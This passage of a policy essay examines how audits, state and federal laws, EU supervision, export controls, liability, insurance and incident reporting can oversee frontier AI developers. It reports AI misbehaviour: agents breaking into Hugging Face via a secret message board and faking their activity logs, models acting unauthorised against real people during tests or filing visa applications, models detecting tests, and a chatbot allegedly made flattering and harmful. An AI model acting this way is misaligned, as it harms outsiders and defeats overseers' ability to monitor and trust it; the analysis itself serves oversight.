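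| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Nobody | None specified |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed auditor | Developer | Developer | Commerce Department | Loss of licence |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer | Developer | A centre in the Commerce Department | Loss of licence |
| Regulatory markets | Developer chooses a private regulator | Developer | Government | Loss of licence |
| Industry body | Undecided | Probably its members | Possibly the body itself | Undecided |

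Both bills and the regulatory markets proposal let the developer choose and pay its auditor, an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment removed. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer and its yearly auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to report what the client would prefer.

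The licence therefore matters because an auditor who loses it loses all her clients. Suppose she has n equally valuable clients, and reporting a problem would lose her one of them. Hiding the problem keeps that client but risks all n, so she does better by reporting it if the chance of exposure is greater than 1/n. That threshold is 10% with ten clients and 50% with two. With only one client, even certain exposure would leave her no worse off than reporting would. Few companies are large enough to need a licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act, so an auditor who specialises in them might have only one or two clients. A large accounting firm has many other clients who might leave after a scandal, but Andersen also had many, and the risk of losing them did not prevent its scandal.

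Lawsuits would add little to the penalty. Both bills protect licensed auditors from claims over a catastrophe unless someone died or suffered serious injury because of the auditor's wilful misconduct. The victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor who had followed the rules could not lose. Without some protection, few auditors would accept the work, because one honest mistake could make them liable for a catastrophe, which both bills define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But the bills also protect careless auditors. A cap on damages would have kept part of the deterrent.

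The FRONTIER Act's rules on losing a licence give auditors a better incentive to report. The Commerce Department must revoke an auditor's licence if a model she verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless she had identified the problem and recommended a fix that would have worked, and the developer ignored it. She can therefore protect her licence by reporting what she finds, which is close to the reward for reporting in Tirole's model. The Great American AI Act draft has no such exception, so an auditor whose good advice was ignored could still lose her licence. The FRONTIER Act's exception might encourage auditors to list every conceivable flaw, but a vague list would not be enough because the fix has to be adequate.

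Licensed auditors would also have to send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and officials could ask for the full version. A developer would have less chance to soften a finding than Anthropic had with METR's October review, which Anthropic was entitled to redact or veto. The department could order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings, the same power that Gujarat's repeat readings relied on. But the bill doesn't say how often the department should do this or require it to use a different auditor. Repeating a fixed share of assessments, chosen at random, would give auditors much more reason to expect exposure than a power that officials may rarely use.

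Regulatory markets would attract skilled people whom a government can't afford, and competition might lead to cheaper and better methods. It might also lead developers to buy from the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice this by monitoring results. That could work for driverless cars, because cars overseen by lenient regulators would crash more often. It would work badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because strict and lenient regulators would both have perfect records until it happened.

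An industry body could help by collecting fees from all its members and assigning the auditors itself, which the bills don't provide for. Its members would also have some reason to be strict with each other, because a disaster at one company could lead to harsh laws for all of them. Partly for this reason, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But AI companies also share an interest in low standards, and a body that they fund and run could be captured from the start.

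States have begun to regulate AI audits without waiting for Congress. According to Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on some of these measures, Illinois now requires frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit. California is creating a register of AI auditors, and only auditors on it will be allowed to offer or carry out AI audits there. State officials will also bring interested groups together to write standards for the auditors. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Licensing and registration can keep out incompetent auditors, but competent ones will still have to please the same people.

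### What developers and auditors want

In September 2026 OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that the company had backed state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. The bill's audits apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI, so there is less reason to suspect that OpenAI supports them to burden smaller rivals, as large companies sometimes do with regulation. But OpenAI would choose and pay its auditor under the bill, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept one it hadn't chosen.

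The voluntary White House accord requires even less. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, or agree on a scope that excludes the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships, and an independent review of their work.

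Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, as she discloses in her article, so it would probably gain from rules that kept out unaccredited rivals. Her main criticism is still sound. Under the accord, a firm that had advised a developer on safety all year could arguably qualify as its outside auditor. But her remedies would mostly make auditors more competent and their conflicts more visible. They would not by themselves stop the developer from replacing an auditor who reported too much.

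A stronger version of the FRONTIER Act could keep its licences but take the choice of auditor away from developers. The Commerce Department would charge each company a fee, draw an auditor at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest, and have another auditor repeat a fifth of the factual checks. Developers would object that a new auditor needs months to understand their systems, and that every change of auditor lets more people see their secrets. Terms of two or three years would reduce both problems. A government that assigned auditors could also send the harshest ones to companies it disliked, which is a good reason to draw them at random and in public.

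## What can governments catch that companies and auditors cannot?

Even a well-paid auditor whom the company did not choose can see only what the company or the law allows. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and they learned that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited the investigation to an 18-day period starting on 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were.

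A state attorney general doesn't have to accept such terms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation, and state law lets him demand documents and testimony. Members of Congress got very little when they asked OpenAI for its records without that kind of legal force.

Governments have classified knowledge, for example of how foreign spies break into power grids, so they may recognise dangers that a company's staff have never heard of. They can also order a company to stop selling a product. Governments can therefore have access, skill and authority that auditors often lack. Officials' incentives to use these powers well depend on who appoints and lobbies them.

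### Making companies disclose what they know

California's SB 53, the law that protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, relies mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish its safety framework and, before releasing a new model, the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. According to Brookings, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The office also receives summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models that developers use internally. The statute, as reprinted by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from public records requests.

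*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, but later rules may come after the harm is done. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and allows officials to check what they say.

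Disclosure has already given outsiders something to check. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had released the model without the special safeguards that its published framework called for on models with a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can word them loosely enough to dispute later what they meant.

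The law failed in a harder case, the Hugging Face attack. At a hearing in August, an official from the emergency services office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had explained the difficulty in July. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

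The agents probably did deceive OpenAI, since METR later found that they had faked parts of their activity logs. It is harder to show that a break-in with little financial damage made a catastrophe materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena point out that the rule is circular, because a company must know how serious an incident is before it has to report it, and the report is meant to help people find that out. They would require companies to report anything unexpected that reveals advanced abilities or a security failure, and would give officials the power to investigate further.

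New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, would not have helped, because it defines a critical safety incident in the same words. It gives developers only 72 hours to report one, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, notes that the act has no whistleblower protections. CalMatters (2025) reported that New York planned to rewrite the act largely to match California's law.

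The penalties are also small. ZwillGen, a law firm, gives SB 53's maximum as $1 million per violation, and the law counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. One fine would cost such a company less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the state has a 10% chance of discovering a violation, the expected fine is at most $100,000, so it outweighs the gain from hiding the violation only if that gain is smaller. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

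California may now go further. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom revived parts of the bill in a September 2026 order to state agencies. Under the resulting recommendations, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing from training through to use, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The legislature may weaken these recommendations, as it weakened earlier bills.

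### Testing models before their release

A government that tests a model itself depends less on what the developer chooses to report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers, and its staff can examine them before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the spring of 2026 and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

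President Trump added a second route on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers and the government choose those partners together.

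The developers' participation is voluntary. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed the government 90 days and that some industry officials wanted only 14. Thirty days is about as long as the shortest audits on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

Unlike an auditor's tests, classified tests let officials check whether a model can find software flaws that only the NSA knows about, without telling the company what those flaws are. But a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which can invalidate a classified test as easily as any other.

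Nobody outside the government can say how much American testing has caught. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Britain's AISI has been more open. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

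AISI had given the models internet access on purpose and switched off some of their safeguards, without real-time monitoring good enough to stop them. Its tests revealed a danger but also exposed outsiders to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and a contractor working with Meta had all let models reach real systems during tests that year. Government testers can evidently make the same mistakes as companies, even without a commercial reason to cut corners.

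The order also has gaps. It sets the threshold by cyber ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never qualify. Nolan's sources say the framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and asks companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. By then a developer may have used the model internally for months. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so a review just before launch would have come too late.

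### Continuing supervision in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act lets officials keep checking a model after its release. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Under the Act's timetable, the office could begin enforcing these companies' duties on 2 August 2026. The postponement the EU agreed in July concerned high-risk systems.

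The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. De Mooy objects that a developer can stay below any such threshold by training more efficiently, or make a model dangerous through later adjustments that need little computing power. The EU has partly dealt with this by letting officials designate smaller models directly, as CSIS notes.

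A developer of one of these models has to test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents to check this. If the documents aren't enough, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

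These powers would work well in the hypothetical case of the skipped biological test. An official who asked for the test records would discover the lapse, and the company would risk a large fine if it sent false ones. But the official would have to think to ask, and the Act doesn't require outside evaluations, so catching such a lapse depends heavily on how many capable people the AI Office employs.

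It is also doubtful how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only inside its own offices in California. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge whether it will use them against a large American company. Its findings could still help other governments because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, the Act allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that sign an agreement to protect it.

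### Taking a product off the market

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Governments normally use export controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The directive barred foreigners from using the models, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it couldn't verify every user's nationality.

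Access returned on 1 July. In the meantime, officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. No auditor could have stopped a product within days and kept it off the market until the company made changes. But the universities, health systems and banks that relied on the models lost them without warning, and De Mooy notes that the government published neither its criteria nor any way to get access restored.

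OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks after the ban. It began with a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day.

Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, and gives his reasoning in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Executive Order 14409 rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing", and no single step since has created a licence. But the government now sets the standards for new models, helps decide who gets them early and influences when the public may have them. Conner also doubts that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic.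 People well to his political right have reached the same conclusion, including a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as a real worry about hackers. The arrangement is weaker than licensing in one respect, because a developer can still release a model without asking and hope to avoid consequences, but it is worse in others. An applicant for a licence knows what to prove and can go to court if officials refuse. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without a law behind it, but a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge.

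Stopping a product this way works only while the developer controls it. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have also left the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating these models.

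| Tool | What officials can see | What they can do | Would they discover the skipped biological test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Seek fines | Only if an employee or the company tells them |
| Executive Order 14409 | A nearly finished model, if the developer offers it | Ask for a delay | Probably not, since the tests concern cyberattacks |
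| EU AI Act | Documents, the model and possibly its source code | Fine the company; restrict or recall the model | Yes, if they ask for the right records |
| Export controls | Nothing new | Bar foreigners from using the model | No, because the controls act on a danger officials already know about |

### The case for secret, voluntary rules

The Trump administration finished its testing framework in early August and showed it to a group of companies at the White House, but would not publish it. Conner reported in October that it was still secret. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism or something else. The order gives grounds for some secrecy, since it provides for classified tests, protection of developers' trade secrets and safeguards against insiders who might leak or steal a model. An enemy could learn from a published list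 of tested abilities what officials fear and what they have overlooked.

Trump's order also argues for light rules. It credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and the government's refusal to burden it with regulation, and says the country needs the best technology quickly to meet threats. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues on its technology site that standards practitioners develop through experience can adapt as AI changes, while a licensing system may become a barrier that protects established companies. A president also can't legally create a permit system for AI without authority from Congress.

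These arguments support voluntary rules more strongly than unpublished ones, because an industry can't learn from rules it hasn't read. De Mooy also shows that a government can keep its methods secret without hiding the rules. For decades, American export controls listed the exact strength of encryption that companies could not freely sell abroad, while the methods for assessing it stayed classified. For AI, officials could publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, how long the review may last and what its possible outcomes are.

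The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations made much the same request in a letter to Trump on 9 September (ARI, 2026). The signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accept that the government may have to withhold some details, but want it to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. Another group, Protect Democracy, has gone to court to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

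Secrecy also removes a check on the testers. If an official misses or ignores a danger, nobody outside can compare the result with other evidence, as outsiders did with METR's reviews of Anthropic. Congress also can't easily correct a process it hasn't seen.

### Too few experts, and most of them in industry

A government with the power to demand documents may still lack the expertise to understand them. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on the resources of the agencies that enforce it. Arnold and Llerena expect states to lack expertise on national security questions, and find it odd that some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. A state agency could therefore receive a report about a dangerous model that its staff can neither assess nor legally share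 with the federal government.

The people who could judge it mostly work for developers, or soon will. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, replaced a former Anthropic employee who reportedly lost the job within four days. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another has gone to the California office that receives SB 53's reports, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. This movement of staff gives regulators skills they badly need, but it also gives an official a reason not to offend a company that may be her next employer. Tirole's supervisor might likewise accept a later job in return for her silence.

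Companies influence the rules more directly by lobbying. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that tech companies' lobbying weakened SB 53. CSIS found that California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluations to the bill in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. The state bills that became law were generally the modest ones that resemble what companies already do, so if the whole industry neglects a practice, the law probably won't require it either.

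Lobbying alone doesn't prove capture, since companies may also know which rules are unworkable. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked for a tougher SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The way the White House presented its testing framework is more worrying, because one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer government-approved models, which would turn a safety review into an advantage for the largest firms.

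### Power without published limits

The ability to stop a release is most useful in an emergency, when officials can't wait for a court or a new law. It is also easy to misuse. Conner imagines an administration that secretly names one political party a "trusted partner" and gives it the newest model before an election, or delays a product because the president's family has invested in a rival. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model is allowed to output.

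Neither is known to have happened, but the history between the administration and Anthropic makes suspicion reasonable. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Conner accepts that the export controls may still have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them too. Without published criteria, neither outsiders nor a developer trying to avoid the next order can tell whether an order is justified or vindictive.

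De Mooy would have the government give written reasons, offer an appeal to a different authority and let the release go ahead if the review runs out of time. Conner would add court review and a possible override by Congress. The release rule is the hardest to get right. If the default is to release, a dangerous model could go out because officials were too short of staff to finish testing it. If the default is to wait, officials can punish a company by doing nothing. A deadline would limit both problems if officials could extend it only once, briefly, and had to name a legal basis for doing so.

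As another remedy, Congress used to be able to give a regulator some independence from the president. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reads the ruling as an attempt to clarify who is responsible for what the government does. The ruling also means that an American AI regulator could lose her job for displeasing the president, which is the kind of dependence Madison wanted to prevent.

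### Checking the government's own AI

Governments use AI as well as regulate it. Caputo notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. The agencies are adopting AI under orders to move faster, while the government cuts the expert staff who might notice the AI's mistakes.

Caputo proposes three changes to the law. An agency would keep a file on the purpose, tests, monitoring and versions of each AI system it uses in decisions. If an update changed a system so much that it amounted to a new rule, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. Judges would defer to an agency's use of AI only if the agency had audited it against set standards. Suppose an update makes a benefits system reject far more disabled applicants. Today each applicant might have to appeal separately, with little idea of the cause. Under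 his scheme, a court could ask for the file and see what the update did.

The promise of deference gives agencies an incentive to look for problems, since a good audit would help them win in court. This incentive is weaker where few people can sue, as with surveillance systems whose targets don't know about them.

A unit inside each agency could carry out the audits. It would have the best access to logs and contracts, but its staff would be under pressure to approve systems their superiors had already bought. They would be more independent if they could report to an inspector general or to Congress. An outside body could write the audit standards, so that agencies couldn't choose easy ones for themselves and small agencies wouldn't each need their own specialists.

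A central office could then review the high-impact systems. It might notice that several agencies rely on the same faulty model, a shared error that no agency could see on its own. Reviewing all 445 systems would be a large but manageable job. At two weeks per system for one reviewer, the office would need about 19 people for a year, and more if it repeated the review after every major update. The White House budget office already has the inventory, so it would be an obvious choice for this work. But it answers to the president, who also wants agencies to adopt AI quickly, and it would struggle to stop an abuse that began with him.

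The Senate confirms only the government's most senior officials, partly because one ordinary employee can do only limited harm. An AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy, so LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress should have to consent before the government uses such a system. Legislators can't vote on every software update, so their consent would have to cover what a system may be used for, who may command it and which changes require a new vote.

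## What do courts, insurers and incident reports add after harm is done?

Regulators and auditors have to know what to look for before anything goes wrong, but courts can respond after the harm is done. Someone hurt by an AI system can sue, and the company may have to pay even if no official foresaw the danger. Insurers get involved because they pay many of these claims, and other companies can learn from incident reports before they make the same mistake.

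### Liability and its limit

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful long before anyone sues. The economist Steven Shavell sets out the standard model in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A company spends x on care, an accident then happens with probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. The best choice for society is the x that minimises

x + p(x)h

A company that never pays for the accidents it causes has no reason to count their expected harm, so it will spend too little on preventing them. If it always has to pay for the full harm, its costs are the same as society's, and it will choose the right amount of care. The court has to measure the harm, but it doesn't need to know how the product works or how to make it safer.

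This rule, strict liability, applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Under the more common negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. To decide that, the court needs a standard of reasonable care, and AI experts have not agreed on one.

Both rules are weaker when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a company treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to them. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, an expected loss of $100 million. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $50 million, so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose only the $2 billion it has, so without the safeguard it expects to pay $20 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Only a developer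 worth more than $5 billion would save money by buying it.

A richer company might not buy it either if victims often lose in court. If victims could trace the harm to the model and prove their case only a quarter of the time, a developer able to pay the full $10 billion would expect to pay $25 million.

Negligence can work better than strict liability when a company has too few assets to cover the harm it might cause, because it owes nothing if it takes reasonable care. Suppose a developer worth $4 billion could halve the same risk by spending $30 million. Under strict liability, this would cut its expected payment from $40 million to $20 million, which saves less than the safeguard costs. Under negligence, it would save the full $40 million, as long as the court's standard of care includes that safeguard.

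In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) uses four considerations to choose between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and what each method costs to run. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But the size of the harm in a catastrophe favours rules, because a developer may be unable to pay for it.

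Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, but smaller developers might not be able to. Anthropic was then one of the smaller developers, with revenue of about $2 billion a year. Its revenue has since grown to $17 billion in a single quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The largest developers can therefore pay for most accidents, but an engineered pandemic could do more damage than any company is worth.

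### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

A law could require the $2 billion developer to insure against the full $10 billion of harm. It wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would be for harm it could never pay for anyway. A fair premium would be $100 million without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, so the requirement would lead the developer to buy the safeguard.

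This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place. If it can't, the premium is $100 million with or without the safeguard, and the developer no longer risks even its own $2 billion. Compulsory insurance would then make the developer less careful than before.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes another method, which is to add punitive damages for smaller accidents that are correlated with risks too large to insure. Suppose a minor accident with the same cause as an uninsurable one has a 10% chance of happening. Adding $800 million to the damages would raise the developer's expected payment by $80 million, and the developer could afford to pay the damages.

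| Arrangement for the $2 billion developer | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $20 million | $50 million | No |
| Full insurance, insurer can check the safeguard | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, insurer can't check it | $100 million | $150 million | No |
| Liability plus $800 million for a minor accident | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |

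*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that courts have never used punitive damages in this way, that the US Constitution may forbid it, and that the signal to developers would be too indirect to change much. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, which gives up the main advantage of acting after the harm.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes rules for AI developers based on those for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to insure against them. Someone would still have to decide which events nearly caused a catastrophe, but would not have to estimate what that catastrophe would have cost.

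### What AI insurers ask of their clients

An insurer loses money if it misjudges a client, so it has a stronger reason than most auditors to investigate carefully. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that before covering a company's AI agents, an insurer should find out whether each agent recommends actions or carries them out, who is responsible for the risks, how often staff override the agent, and what the test and incident logs contain. The paper also recommends that insurers run regular technical tests, because clients often fill in questionnaires wrongly, sometimes on purpose.

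Few insurers seem to require this much yet. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses public material to examine 26 insurance products and exclusions, and links only one AI policy to a specific audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, offers that policy, and the audit standard requires AI systems to pass tests every quarter. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims are also demanding documented controls on bias.

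Other insurers are leaving the market. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. By Shavell's reasoning, an exclusion might make a client with plenty of assets more careful, because it would have to pay for its own mistakes. But it also removes an insurer that might have inspected the client, and victims of a client without assets may get nothing.

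The AI insurance policies on sale pay at most $50 million, or 0.5% of the $10 billion harm in the example. Trout and colleagues think coverage in the billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and standards. Several of these researchers work for insurers and brokers, which would profit from a larger market.

A fault in one widely used model is harder to insure against. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year, and rarely more than $20 million. If all the clients instead depend on one model with a 1% chance of failing each year, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers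 losses of this kind across many clients.

Insurers can also be poor checkers. Critics whom Trout cites describe insurers that charged too little to win customers, or helped clients avoid liability through superficial compliance and hiding information. Liability policies also usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so insurers stand to lose less from developer concealment and abuse of command than from accidents.

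### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and use it more. They say that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety.

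The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT. Some also ask for limits on self-improving AI unless its developer can show that it is aligned with human values. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports dozens of private suits.

OpenAI replies that it has protections for young users that many rivals lack, such as parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It also says that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Imperfection is a reasonable defence against a claim about one bad answer, but a weaker one against the charge of misleading the public, which depends on what the company knew and said. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

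Lawsuits could cost a company enough to change how it behaves. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. That settlement is 18,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

A lawsuit can also bring out facts that an audit might not. During discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. An auditor usually examines a company's current controls, within limits the company has accepted, while a plaintiff's lawyer can ask who knew about a danger two years ago, who proposed a fix and why a manager rejected it. Suits by American states against tobacco companies in the 1990s brought out millions of pages of internal documents, including research the companies had kept from the public.

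In the invented case of the skipped biological test, discovery could force the company to hand over the launch form and the research lead's messages about it, but nobody would have grounds to ask for them until the model had hurt someone. Companies can withhold their lawyers' confidential advice, judges can seal trade secrets, and many suits settle before the public sees any evidence. Discovery may even discourage a company from studying a risk, because the study could be used against it.

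### Reporting incidents that hurt nobody

Near misses rarely lead to a lawsuit or an insurance claim, but they can reveal the same faults that a disaster would. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance a year of one kind of break-in by its own models. A developer that relies on its own experience will see one about every ten years, but if all five share reports, each will hear of one about every two years.

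Disclosures in 2026 showed that several organisations had let models reach real systems during tests that year. An early report from one of them might have led the others to check their own arrangements. But companies can report only what they notice, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its own incidents.

The US government's AI task force wants to hear about such events sooner. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In October its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action, according to Stan. Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company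 that stayed silent.

Threats may also discourage reports if a company expects to be punished for the incident itself. Trout and colleagues suggest requiring companies to disclose severe incidents, as they already must for serious cyberattacks, and letting them report others anonymously to a database like the one NASA runs for aviation. They also point to anaesthesia, where researchers used insurers' pooled malpractice claims to develop better practices, which helped reduce deaths sharply. California's reporting rules would not produce such a record for AI because they mostly cover only incidents that cause actual harm.

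### Waymo and harm that people can recover from

Checks after incidents have worked fairly well on Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

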